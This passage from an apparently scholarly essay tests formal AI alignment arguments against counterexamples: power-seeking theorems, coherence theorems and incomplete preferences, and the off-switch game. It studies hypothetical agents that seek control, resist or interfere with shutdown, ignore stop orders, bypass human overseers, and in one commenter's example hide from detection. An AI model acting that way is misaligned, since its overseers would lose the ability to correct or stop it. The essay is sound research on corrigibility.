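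The philosopher Dmitri Gallow asked how much follows if one assumes very little about an agent's desires. According to Thorstad, Gallow found that convergence then holds only for preserving options, preserving one's current goals, and leaving less of the future to chance. This fits well with what the power-seeking theorems proved. Gallow also argues that disempowering humans might close options off, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Thorstad draws the general lesson that anyone who wants to show that agents will seek power in a troubling sense has to assume more about the agents.

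In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) argues that results resting on substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment give only limited support to instrumental convergence, because Bostrom's thesis was about a wide range of goals and situations. Tarsney formalises power similarly to Turner and finds some truth in the thesis, but considers it of limited use for predicting what future agents will do. He expects it to be more predictive if agents have the opportunity to acquire absolute or near-absolute power.

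The small case suggests one reason why. Suppose the agent has a third action, Control, after which it can still choose among shutdown, the library and the garden without penalty. For a perfectly patient agent, Control is at least as good as any alternative in all six permutations. The outcomes available after Control include those of the other actions, so the argument needs no relabelled copies and Dreamland cannot refute it. Real attempts to gain control have drawbacks and can fail, and when the model includes this, whether Control is best again depends on the agent's goals.

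### The four tests applied

| Revision | New condition comes from the proof | Checkable without the conclusion | Wider claim openly withdrawn | Explains the failure or reaches new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softened claim (2019) | No new condition | The old hypothesis was not | Yes | Explains the detour through trade school |
| Symmetry and separate outcomes (2021) | Yes | Yes, from a map of the environment | Partly | Explains the one-way street |
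| Retargetability (2022) | Yes | Easily for simple procedures, hardly for trained networks | No narrowing to declare | Reaches agents that are not optimal |
| Training-compatible goals (2023) | No, from a question about training | The set perhaps, the agent's membership hardly | States its simplifying assumptions | Reaches some trained agents, if the assumptions hold |

The 2019 post is an outright and unusually candid withdrawal. Turner named the people who had found the problem and softened the language of his earlier post. The 2021 conditions come close to lemma-incorporation, because the swap needs both the relabelled copy and the separation of outcomes. They rate only "partly" for openness because a reader of the abstract learns that certain symmetries are sufficient but not how easily chance destroys them. The added "immediately" is a smaller lapse in openness, since Turner admitted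 on the forum that he had underspecified the claim but did not mark the change in the paper. None of this is monster-barring, because he did not redefine "power" or "optimal" to exclude Ofer's cases.

Retargetability is the best of the four revisions by these tests. Unlike the usual revision, it replaces a restrictive condition with a weaker one, which is how it could enlarge the theorem's domain. The extension to training-compatible goals is harder to classify because it responds to a doubt about coverage rather than to a counterexample. None of the four resolves Dreamland. To do so, a revision would have to specify which outcomes training can teach an agent to tell apart. That condition would have to come from studying training, because the swap works equally well for any list of outcomes.

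## Restricting a theorem to expected-utility maximisers: coherence

The power-seeking theorems assume an agent that already has something to optimise. Alignment theorists have a separate argument for expecting capable agents to have consistent goals, which is that inconsistent goals lead to waste. *Coherence theorems*, a page on Arbital, an online encyclopedia that carried much early writing on alignment, borrows an example from the AI theorist Steve Omohundro. Someone who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland will keep paying for taxis around the same three cities. The page then suggests a general theorem, that an agent whose behaviour fits no consistent ordering "must be executing dominated strategies". A strategy is dominated if another available strategy does better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. A money pump is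 a series of trades that leads an agent into such a loss.

The informal claim is that an agent will follow dominated strategies unless it maximises expected utility, the probability-weighted average of one utility function. If sufficiently capable agents avoid dominated strategies, it follows that they maximise expected utility. Many writers add that such agents will gather resources and resist shutdown.

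### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

The theorem people usually have in mind dates from the 1940s and is the work of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns lotteries, which yield outcomes with known probabilities. Write X ≿ Y when the agent likes X at least as much as Y. If Y ≿ X holds too, the agent is indifferent. If it doesn't, the agent strictly prefers X, written X ≻ Y. There are four axioms:

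- Completeness: for any X and Y, either X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X, or both.
- Transitivity: if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z.
- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then mixing each with the same Z in the same proportion changes nothing, so pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z whenever 0 < p < 1.
- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some other mixture is worse. No outcome is so good or so bad that the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.

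An agent's preferences satisfy all four exactly when there is a utility function u such that

X ≿ Y if and only if E[u(X)] ≥ E[u(Y)].

The theorem does not mention trades or losses, so the informal claim needs a separate argument that an agent loses something by violating an axiom. That is easy to show for a cycle of strict preferences, because a trader can charge the agent a cent for each swap. But the transitivity axiom is about ≿, and an agent can violate it without having a cycle. Suppose X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, but not X ≿ Z. If the agent ranks every pair, then Z ≻ X, and the trader can exploit the loop Z ≻ X ≿ Y ≿ Z. If the agent has no ranking of X and Z, there is no loop. In his 2022 book of money-pump arguments, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson argues for transitivity, independence and continuity, but each of these arguments assumes completeness, the axiom that the agent ranks every pair.

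In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that none of the other theorems people cite will do instead. Savage's theorem and the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem also derive a utility function from axioms, without reference to losses. Dutch book arguments do concern sure losses, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. Cox's theorem is also about belief. The complete class theorem comes closest. It implies that a policy is undominated only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to the possible circumstances. But it assumes that the agent can rank the results of its actions in each circumstance, which means it assumes completeness.

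### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

Rohin Shah had already attacked the argument at a different point, in 2018. Let h be everything that has happened so far, and let π be a policy that responds to h with the action π(h). Now define a utility function over histories and actions:

U(h, a) = 1 if a = π(h), and 0 otherwise.

The policy π scores 1 at every step, and no policy can do better. If the agent's actions affect how long the run lasts, U must also stay at 0 after the first departure from π, because otherwise the agent might depart once to survive and collect more points later. By this construction, a robot that lies on the floor and twitches is an expected-utility maximiser, and so is a program that always picks the option labelled "A".

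Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, illustrates the same freedom with a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller wanted a few days in Paris, so the trip is not a money pump, even though it leaves them back home with less money.

The twitching robot refutes the step from "maximises expected utility" to "pursues goals", and with it the conclusions about resources and shutdown. It doesn't refute the informal claim as worded, which is about agents that maximise no utility function. If every agent maximises some utility function, that claim applies to no agent. A critical reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, grants that Shah's argument is technically sound but says it misses a connection between the axioms and goal-directed behaviour. Shah himself thinks people are likely to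 build goal-directed systems, but he argues that this is a prediction about people and training that doesn't follow from the axioms.

### An agent that cannot rank two options

Thornley's counterexample is an agent with incomplete preferences. Between some options, it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, meaning that it neither prefers one option nor is indifferent between them. Like an indifferent agent, it may sometimes pick one option and sometimes the other, but a small bonus shows the difference. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take whichever pot gets an extra dollar. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and may still have none when the egg comes with a dollar.

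Let A+ be a slightly improved version of A. The agent strictly prefers A+ to A, and has a gap between B and each of them. It starts with A+, and a trader offers B in exchange. The agent may accept, since it doesn't prefer A+ to B. The trader then offers A for B, and the agent may accept again. It now has A when it could have kept A+, even though it knew about both offers in advance.

The agent's preferences did not compel it to trade at either step. Thornley therefore gives it a rule that forbids choosing anything strictly worse than an option it has already turned down. The agent turned down A+ when it took B, so it refuses A and ends with B. The rule prevents the loss without completing the preferences. An agent that started with B and never gave up A+ could still swap B for A.

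The rule will not make an agent that can see ahead act against its own preferences. Suppose the agent turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. The rule causes trouble only if it forbids Y for being worse than X, and Z is worse than Y. But then Z is also worse than X, because strict preferences are transitive. An agent that could see ahead would have known that both remaining options were worse than X, and would have taken X. An agent that can't see ahead may still lose out, but the cause is its ignorance of the later options.

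No utility function over these items represents the agent. When offered A+, A and B, it picks either A+ or B, so a utility function would have to assign those two equal utility. B+, an improved version of B, would then have higher utility than A+. Yet the agent still sometimes picks A+ when offered A+, B and B+. Since the agent also avoids dominated strategies, it is a global counterexample to the informal claim, but only if the items themselves are the outcomes. If whole histories are the outcomes, Shah's construction provides a utility function for this agent, as it does for any other.

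Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) develops the idea behind Thornley's rule into a set of theorems. Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never force it to accept a sure loss, and opportunistic if it also never accepts a sure loss without being forced to or passes up a sure gain. Under certainty, an agent is unexploitable if it has no cycle of weak preferences that contains a strict one, even if it looks only one step ahead.

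To be opportunistic, the agent needs a rule for choosing between plans. Under Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent discards every plan that is worse than another available plan, and then every plan it likes exactly as much as a discarded one. The rule also excludes any plan that was worse than another plan available earlier. In the trading example, ending with A stays ruled out even after A+ is no longer available.

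Petersen proves that, under certainty, an agent that follows this rule only reaches outcomes that were acceptable from the starting point. The same holds under uncertainty for an agent that replans at each step, provided that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. The result also holds, without that condition, for an agent that reasons backwards from the end of the decision tree. The theorems assume finite trees and stable preferences, but don't limit the number of options or trades.

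They also rely on a way of comparing uncertain plans. Petersen describes the agent by a set of utility functions and counts one plan as better than another when every function in the set ranks it higher. Suppose an agent can't rank A against B, even with a dollar added to either one. A coin toss decides which of two closed boxes contains A and which contains B, and someone then adds a dollar to the left box. Philosophers still disagree about whether the agent must prefer the left box. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* defends the principle that it must, since the left box offers the same chances of A and B as the right box, plus a dollar. A rival principle allows the agent to have no preference, since it couldn't rank the boxes' actual contents however the coin landed. Petersen's method favours the left box, because every utility function in the set does.

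### A looser meaning, or one more condition

A commenter on Thornley's post objected to its definition of "coherence theorem". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did much to popularise these arguments, had used the term for any result showing that an agent without some self-defeating habit will look consistent in some respect. The commenter thought that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem would surely count under that definition, and that Thornley's title was therefore misleading.

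The best case for this reply is that Yudkowsky's wording came first, so it wasn't invented to exclude the incomplete agent. Arbital, too, qualifies its stronger sentence about such theorems with "broadly speaking". By the standard applied earlier to Cauchy's use of "polyhedron", this is evidence for the reply. Thornley answered that however one fills in X and Y, either no such theorem exists or it doesn't support the conclusion that capable agents maximise expected utility. That seems decisive against the argument for risk, though not against the vocabulary. Of the responses Lakatos described, the reply is closest to monster-barring, since people can keep saying "coherence theorems" while claiming less by it.

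Shah replied to Thornley that completeness is simply a further condition. He offered a small theorem of his own about an agent that names a price for moving from any possible world to any other. If no round trip costs the agent money, its strict preferences contain no cycle. The theorem doesn't list completeness as an assumption, but its notation assumes it, because a function has to return a price for every pair of worlds. This is a clear example of a hidden lemma. Shah argued that anyone who states a theorem in English leaves out conditions like this, and that it is unreasonable to call the English sentence false for that reason. Thornley held that leaving out a condition matters if the conclusion fails without it.

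Von Neumann and Morgenstern did state completeness as an assumption, and their theorem uses it to assign utilities. The utility of X is found by comparing X with a lottery that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst outcome otherwise. The agent prefers X when p is low and the lottery when p is high, and u(X) is the value of p at which it switches. An agent with a gap in its preferences may prefer X for p below 0.4 and the lottery for p above 0.6, but have no ranking in between, so there is no single value to assign to u(X).

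Aumann published a utility theory without the completeness axiom in 1962. Nau, in *The shape of incomplete preferences*, drops completeness from a related system of axioms and finds that a convex set of expected utilities represents the agent, instead of the single one that is enough when preferences are complete. So making completeness an explicit condition is lemma-incorporation, and it also led to a more general theorem, as Lakatos would have hoped.

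But with completeness as a condition, the theorem no longer gives any reason to think that capable agents have complete preferences. The money-pump argument was supposed to provide that reason, but agents that follow Thornley's rule avoid the pump. Nor is completeness obviously a requirement of rationality. *Incomplete preferences and rational framing effects* (2022) calls the axiom "normatively dubious" in a discussion of human choice.

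### Values over the final state only

John Wentworth and David Lorell responded to the triviality problem by restricting what an agent may care about. Their theorem, which they presented in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), concerns a deterministic environment, where each action has one certain result. Only the state at a final time T has value. Working backwards, the value of being in state S at an earlier time t is the best value that the agent can still reach:

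V[S, t] = max V[S′, t + 1], over all states S′ reachable from S in one step.

A policy is optimal if it always moves to a reachable state with the highest value. Suppose that, at some time, it moves to X from one state and to Y from another, although it could have reached either from both. Each choice is optimal only if the chosen state is worth at least as much as the other, so both are optimal only if X and Y have equal value. The final states they lead to must then have equal value too. If a chain of such equalities connects all the final states, the policy is optimal only when every final state has the same value, in which case the agent's choices don't matter. Wentworth and Lorell prove that the policies with such a chain are exactly those that are optimal only in this case.

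For example, take an environment where any state is reachable from any other, and a policy that always stays put. Staying put is optimal everywhere only if all states have equal value. This policy fails a test that every policy passed under Shah's construction. Wentworth and Lorell point out that the restriction to final values is essential. If earlier steps can also carry rewards, one can reward whatever the policy does, and every policy becomes optimal again. They also expect the result to survive small errors, with near-equalities instead of equalities. Uncertainty about the current state is more serious because, they say, the proof then fails.

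This is a good revision. The new condition has a specific role in the proof, and Wentworth and Lorell list what they don't expect to generalise. But Thornley's agent is still a counterexample. Suppose the agent has one chance to swap and never trades across the gap. It keeps A when it could have B, keeps B when it could have A or A+, and keeps A+ when it could have B. None of these choices leaves it with something worse than it could have had. Yet if the agent is optimal, the theorem requires A, B and A+ to have equal values, which contradicts the agent's preference for A+ over A. The theorem is correct that no useful single ranking fits this behaviour, but it doesn't follow that the agent has lost anything. The theorem again assumes completeness, because the values V are numbers and any two numbers are comparable.

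Wentworth and Lorell answer that coherence is about revealed preferences, which an observer would infer from an agent's choices. The agent may have some other kind of preference inside it, but coherence arguments still apply to the preferences inferred from its choices. This position is consistent, but it changes what "loss" means, because the agent may have no reason to avoid something that counts as a loss only by an observer's ranking.

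### Reasons for an agent to complete its preferences

Wentworth and Lorell had earlier argued in *Why Not Subagents?* that an agent with incomplete preferences has a reason to change. One can picture such an agent as a committee of two subagents, each with its own utility function and a veto. Suppose a coin toss will decide which of two offers the committee gets. The offer on heads would raise the first member's utility by 5 and lower the second's by 1. The offer on tails would lower the first member's utility by 1 and raise the second's by 5. If the committee waits until after the toss to decide, the member who would lose vetoes the offer. Before the toss, accepting whichever offer comes is worth 2 to each member on average, so both want to commit to it. The committee then acts like an agent that maximises the sum of the two utilities, and such an agent has complete preferences.

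In this example, Petersen's rule discards the plan of refusing both offers, since accepting both is better for each member. It still permits accepting only the first offer, which is worth 2.5 to one member and −0.5 to the other, or only the second, which reverses those values. So the rule leaves the preferences incomplete, but it excludes an agent that declines every trade across a gap.

Wentworth objected in the comments under *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that an agent picks a plan at the outset and then behaves as if its preferences were complete. Petersen and Eric Chen, who cowrote the relevant part of the post, had compared the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule between a bale of hay and a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off, anyone can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't show that it prefers hay to water. Petersen also proved limits on how far repeated choices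 can complete an agent's preferences when it doesn't foresee its decision tree. If no new options appear, the choices don't complete the preferences at all. If new options appear, the number of mutually incomparable options bounds the effect. The agent keeps the best option of each kind and may still choose any of them.

Wentworth and Lorell's argument resembles monster-adjustment, since it redescribes the incomplete agent as a committee that will turn out to be complete. It is a better reply than that label suggests, because it predicts what the agent will do and gives a mechanism. But it isn't yet a theorem about all incomplete agents. Wentworth expected a single agent with the same preferences to make the same commitments as a committee, but said he had never worked through the mathematics.

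Grace claims, more modestly, that agents are under pressure to become coherent, not that intelligence logically implies coherence. She objects to Shah that a behaviour can be *possible* for an expected-utility maximiser and still be unlikely. She also distinguishes looking coherent from being coherent. Two parked cars may look alike from outside, though the couple in one is happy to sit and talk and the couple in the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Only the second couple has a conflict to settle, and they will probably drive off in the end. Likewise, an agent's internal preferences may conflict even if some utility function fits everything it has done. The agent might then correct itself, its developers might correct it, or more coherent competitors might displace it. Grace guesses that such corrections usually make agents more goal-directed, because conflict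 wastes effort.

She argues that the pressure can't be overwhelming, because people still fail well-known tests of coherence after hundreds of thousands of years. Coherence arguments may also not apply to a system without anything like preferences, although its makers' preferences could create a similar pressure. She also points out that an incentive doesn't guarantee an outcome.

It is less clear that the pressure favours completeness. Grace imagines a creature that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls. She expects it to settle on a single price, such as twelve. By the bonus test, this creature has a preferential gap. It could lose five blue balls by buying at fifteen and selling at ten. But if it refuses to end up with less than it has already turned down, it avoids that loss and has no pressure to settle on twelve. Simplicity might still be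 a reason to expect complete preferences, since an agent with a single price doesn't need to remember past offers, but that reason has little to do with dominated strategies.

### Choosing between broad and narrow outcomes

Defenders of the theorem have to decide what counts as an outcome. If an outcome can be a whole history, every agent maximises some utility function, including the twitching robot and the agent that won't compare A with B, so the theorem applies to every agent but rules out no behaviour. If an outcome is something narrower, such as the final state, the theorem rules out some behaviour but applies only to agents that care about final states and can rank them all.

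A commenter on the toy theorem complained that people switch between two meanings of "maximiser". When they argue for danger, they mean an agent that looks like a maximiser inside, or relative to some restricted set of resources, but when challenged they defend the harmless claim that some utility function represents the agent. The commenter asked why a superintelligence should come from the smaller class of agents that are maximisers in the first sense.

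The best available answer is that training selects for agents that care about outcomes. Developers grade many AI systems on later results, and an agent that keeps returning to where it started gets a poor grade. Such training would also weed out an agent that valued particular sequences of twitches. This seems right, and it gives some reason to expect agents that care about outcomes. But the argument rests entirely on the premise about training, whose truth doesn't depend on the theorem. The premise also doesn't settle whether training closes preferential gaps, since an agent that never takes a dominated path might get just as good a grade with gaps as without them.

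### Building the excluded agent

Thornley later proposed using incomplete preferences to design an agent that lets people switch it off (the Incomplete Preferences Proposal). A useful agent should care how well things go both while it runs and if it shuts down, but it shouldn't use any resources to cause or prevent shutdown.

No ordinary expected-utility maximiser can behave like this, as Wentworth realised in his discussion with Petersen. Let q be an outcome in which the agent keeps running, and let p₁ and p₂ be outcomes in which it shuts down, with p₂ the better of the two. If the agent would give up nothing to move between p₁ and q in either direction, then u(p₁) = u(q). By the same reasoning, u(p₂) = u(q), so u(p₁) = u(p₂), which contradicts the agent's preference for p₂. Even the smallest bonus on one side breaks indifference, whereas a preferential gap can survive one. Thornley therefore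 gives the agent preferences between runs of the same length and preferential gaps between runs of different lengths. The off-switch game, by contrast, keeps a single utility function and makes the agent unsure what that function is.

The gaps don't make an agent safe by themselves. An agent that picked freely between being on and being off might pick "on" and then defend its choice. Thornley adds further principles to prevent this. Petersen describes one of them as meaning, roughly, that the agent doesn't mind shifting probability between runs that end at different times. Petersen agrees that the gaps are not enough, but had not yet worked out formally how an agent with all of Thornley's principles would behave under Dynamic Strong Maximality.

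Wentworth's worry about trading subagents applies here in a sharper form. Suppose two situations are equally likely. The agent's ranking of shutdown outcomes gives shutdown a value of 10 in the first and 2 in the second. Its separate ranking of outcomes in which it continues gives continuing a value of 2 in the first and 10 in the second. If people press the button half the time in each situation, both rankings average 6. If the agent instead causes a press in the first situation and prevents one in the second, shutdown is just as likely overall, but both averages rise to 10. An agent could therefore be indifferent to how *often* it shuts down and still have a reason to interfere with the button. Petersen called collusion between subagents the major initial hurdle to building an agent out of them, but noted that the theorems don't assume subagents.

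Another commenter described an agent that has A and can reach A+ only by going through B. If the agent refuses to go through B, it passes up a sure gain, but if it does go through B, it is steering between being on and being off. The commenter's example was an agent that arranges to restart in better conditions, then shuts down for a while to avoid detection. Petersen replied that the rule allows the agent to end with either B or A+, so it has no reason to shift probability from one to the other. That is true, but the rule no longer allows the agent to stay at A, which was the commenter's complaint.

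In Lakatos's dialogue, a pupil defends his counterexamples by comparing them to "hopeful monsters", the geneticists' name for freakish mutants that may start a new line of evolution. Thornley's agent fits this description because it entered the debate as an exception to a claim about rational agents, and researchers would now like to build it. The comparison is imperfect because Thornley's agent began as a description, whereas the nested cubes that contradicted Euler's formula already existed in mineral collections. Experimenters have since started to train simple agents with preferences like those of Thornley's agent.

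### How the replies fare on the four tests

| Reply | Condition comes from the proof | Checkable without the conclusion | Wider claim openly withdrawn | Explains the failure or reaches new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Coherence theorem" has a looser meaning | No new condition | Nothing to check | No | No |
| Completeness is a further condition | Yes | Yes, by offering small bonuses | Yes, if the author also drops the claim about all capable agents | Explains the incomplete agent and leads to sets of utilities |
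| Only the final state has value | Yes | Easily in a toy environment, hardly in a trained network | Yes, with a list of limits | Explains the twitching robot but not the incomplete agent |
| Agents will complete their preferences | No | Not until someone proves when they would | No | Would reach incomplete agents, if proved |
| Coherence is a pressure | No | Yes, by watching agents change | Yes | Predicts a direction of change |

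The explicit completeness condition does best. It is weakest on openness, because an author can mention completeness in passing and then proceed as though the argument about capable agents still worked. The toy theorem is almost as good, and would be better if its reliance on completeness were stated as plainly as its reliance on final values.

Grace's version is hard to place on Lakatos's list because it is no longer about every agent, only about what usually happens. One well-behaved agent with incomplete preferences therefore doesn't refute it. It can be tested by checking whether systems become more consistent as they become more capable, which researchers have begun to measure in language models. If the models turn out to rank nearly everything, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem will describe them approximately, but the evidence for that will be the measurements and not the money-pump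 argument.

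## Turning hidden assumptions into stated ones: the off-switch game

The off-switch game is an older proposal than Thornley's for an agent that accepts shutdown. Both respond to a problem that Nate Soares and colleagues posed in 2015. In a definition that *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes, they called an AI system corrigible if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", although most goals would give it a reason to resist. They asked five things of such a system:

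- It shuts down when someone presses the button.
- It does not stop people from pressing the button.
- It does not press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
- Any agents it builds obey shutdown commands too.
- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Soares and colleagues tried modifying an agent's utility function so that it would let people switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) write that the best result was a robot indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. They wanted a robot with a positive reason to leave the switch alone. They claim informally that a machine will let people switch it off if it is uncertain what those people want.

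### The three moves and the theorem

The robot is considering one action, which is worth U to the human. It wants whatever is best for her, but it has only a probability distribution over U. It can do one of three things:

- Act without asking, which brings U.
- Switch itself off, which brings 0.
- Propose the action and wait. The human then either approves, which brings U, or switches the robot off, which brings 0.

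Write π(U) for the probability that the human approves an action worth U. Waiting brings E[π(U)·U] on average, and the better of the other two moves brings max{E[U], 0}. The robot's incentive to defer is the difference:

Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max{E[U], 0}.

A rational human, as the paper defines her, approves if U is at least 0 and presses the switch otherwise. Waiting then keeps every gain and avoids every loss. A robot that would otherwise have acted is better off by the losses it avoids, and one that would have switched itself off is better off by the gains it would have missed. Therefore

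Δ = min{E[U | U > 0]·Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0]·Pr(U < 0)}.

The robot's incentive to defer to the human is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The argument is the same as the one showing that free information never makes a decision worse on average.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Deferring to a perfect human is worth 6, because she approves the good action and blocks the bad one. If she makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring is worth

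0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e,

which beats acting only while e is below 0.4. Now let the robot be 99% sure that the action is good. Acting is worth 9.8 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10e, so the threshold falls to 0.01. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also describes the robot's belief by a probability p that the action is good. In this example, with p above one half, the threshold is always 1 − p, which is the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts. So the robot defers only to someone who errs less often than it does.

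The more confident the robot is, the smaller the loss it will accept in order to ask. Deferring to a perfect human gains 4 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, so if asking reduced the payoff by 0.2, the confident robot would stop asking. As Garber, Subramani and colleagues note in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the main results require that asking for feedback not reduce the payoff.

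### Humans who make mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues supplied the first counterexample themselves, an autonomous car driving a toddler to preschool. The car has good information about what it should do, and the toddler would press the off switch for no good reason. The proof fails at the step that replaces the human's policy, π(U), with a rational human's choice.

If the robot is certain of U, it can gain nothing by waiting, and waiting is optimal only if the human makes the right choice. The paper's formula for this case has its two branches swapped, which would mean that Δ, the incentive to defer, is never negative. This is a small local counterexample in Lakatos's sense. With the branches corrected, Δ is −U·(1 − π(U)) when U is positive and U·π(U) when U is negative, so the conclusion still holds.

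For a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they then derive a version that allows for error:

Δ = σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·Pr(C).

Here π′ is the rate at which approval becomes more likely as U rises, and C is the event that the human overrules what the robot would have done. The second term is the robot's expected loss if the switch went off at random. The first term compensates for this loss if the robot is uncertain enough and the human responsive enough. A toddler's approval hardly depends on U, so the first term is close to zero in the car example.

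This revision includes the failed step in the theorem as a quantity, and it covers fallible humans rather than only perfect ones. Its condition is barely independent of its conclusion, since the formula rearranges the definition of Δ. Measuring π in practice also requires an independent way to tell which approvals were mistakes.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. If a designer makes it more uncertain than that, it becomes less useful, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from.

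*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) extended the analysis to a series of orders, from which the robot infers what the human wants. The optimal robot does at least as well on average as one that follows every order, and it follows every order if and only if the human is rational. As it learns about a fallible human, it becomes less obedient, until it follows only the orders that are best. Milli and colleagues take this as an argument for some autonomy, provided that the robot's model of the human is right.

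### Robots with the wrong model

That proviso is demanding. Milli and colleagues give an example with three actions that score (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) on two features. The human's reward is a weighted sum of the features, and no choice of weights makes the middle action the single best. A robot that relies on this model will never follow an order to take the middle action. If that action were "stop", the robot would ignore every request to stop, however uncertain it was about the weights.

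*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) builds a counterexample from a programming error. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the more general setting behind the off-switch game. In CIRL, a robot serves a human whose reward function only she knows. In the counterexample, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. A risky plan is worth 2 − 52θ to her, so either 2 or −50, while a safe plan is worth 1. With probability 0.1, a sign error in the robot's code makes it value the risky plan at 2 + 52θ.

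The faulty robot is just as uncertain about θ as a correct one. But it values the risky plan at either 2 or 54, so it never has a reason to prefer the safe plan or shutdown, which is worth 0. It knows that people occasionally give wrong orders, and it treats an order to shut down as one of those. In 5% of games it causes a loss of 50, an average of 2.5 per game. Since no game can bring more than 2, the average result is negative whatever orders the human gives.

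Carey's robot is uncertain about what the human wants and still ignores her, which refutes the informal claim but not the theorem. The theorem guarantees a positive incentive to defer only if the robot's uncertainty includes the possibility that the action is worse than shutdown, and this robot rules that out.

Carey traces the failure to the assumption that the robot's beliefs about the reward are correct, given what it has observed. This lemma was not quite hidden, since Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had assumed "for now" that the robot's initial belief matched the true distribution, and had left errors in the model to future work. Writing the assumption into the theorem as a condition is easy, but checking it would require verifying the robot's prior beliefs, its reward function and the way it classifies actions. Carey concludes that the theorems "are no substitute for a working shutdown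 button".

Milli and colleagues proposed a partial check in which the robot obeys for a fixed number of steps while testing whether its model predicts the human's orders. If the predictions fail, the robot obeys from then on. Carey gives a counterexample in which the robot's model treats a good action and a bad action as the same action. The human always chooses the good one, so the robot's predictions look perfect, but when the robot starts to act on its own, it always performs the bad one.

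Carey identified the guilty lemma, but instead of making it a condition of the theorem, he recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that overrides everything else. The human in the example can then order the safe plan and shut the robot down if it disobeys, for an average of 0.9. This works only if the faulty robot must pass through a state where the module operates, and Carey admits that simple ways of making the robot indifferent to avoiding that state fail when avoiding it brings even a tiny reward. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records a debate about robots using shutdown as evidence about their reward, which Milli and colleagues considered a feature and Carey considered a bug.

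### Robots that know something the human does not

Garber and colleagues kept the human rational and the robot's beliefs correct, and changed only who knows what. In their example, the human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The robot has a piece of code that suits only one of the versions, and only the robot knows which. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

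| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always asks, the human's best reply is to refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and approve on version 2.0, where it is 2. The average over all four cases is then 1. The pair can raise it to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4 if the robot runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. This is the only optimal arrangement, so a robot that is uncertain, well-meaning and correct about the odds bypasses a rational human.

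The assumption that the human knows U was hidden in the word "rational". In the 2016 proof, a rational human approves exactly when U is at least 0, which requires both good judgement and knowledge of U. A footnote in the paper mentions that the human might know something the robot does not, but the file example also depends on what the robot knows.

Garber and colleagues replace this assumption with a condition they call redundant observations. The robot's observation is redundant if it gives no information about the state of the world beyond what the human's observation gives. In that case, some optimal arrangement has the robot always wait. The proof is short. A player who knows everything relevant that the other knows can decide alone without making any mistake the other could have corrected. The human needs to know only as much as the robot, so the result also covers partly informed humans,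 whom the original theorem left out.

A designer can check this condition from who sees what, without working out how the robot will behave. It also suggests a fix for the file example. If the robot can tell the human which code it has, she can approve in exactly the two good cases, and the average rises to 2.

But getting closer to the condition doesn't always make the robot ask more. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the robot always asks if the human can see only the first digit of the version number. If she can see the whole number, then in the best arrangement the robot runs one type of code without asking. Extra information allows better combinations of acting and asking, and some of those involve less asking. Garber and colleagues also construct games in which adding one message to those the robot can send changes it from always waiting to almost never waiting.

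Garber and colleagues argue that the payoff function may leave out some of what people care about, so maximising it may not justify the loss of human control. This is why they see a concern even though the robot bypasses the human only when that raises the payoff it shares with the human. They leave open how often examples like theirs occur outside the paper.

### Rewarding deference directly

All these robots defer, when they do, because deferring serves the human. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown command as an emergency stop, whose value doesn't depend on the task in hand. With a non-Archimedean utility, some considerations outweigh any amount of others, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom rules out. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives safety a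 similar priority but uses ordinary numbers. The robot's score has five parts:

| Part | Score |
|---|---|
| U₁, deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting or switching off without asking |
| U₂, switch access | 0 if the off switch is as likely to work as before, otherwise down to −1 |
| U₃, truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise |
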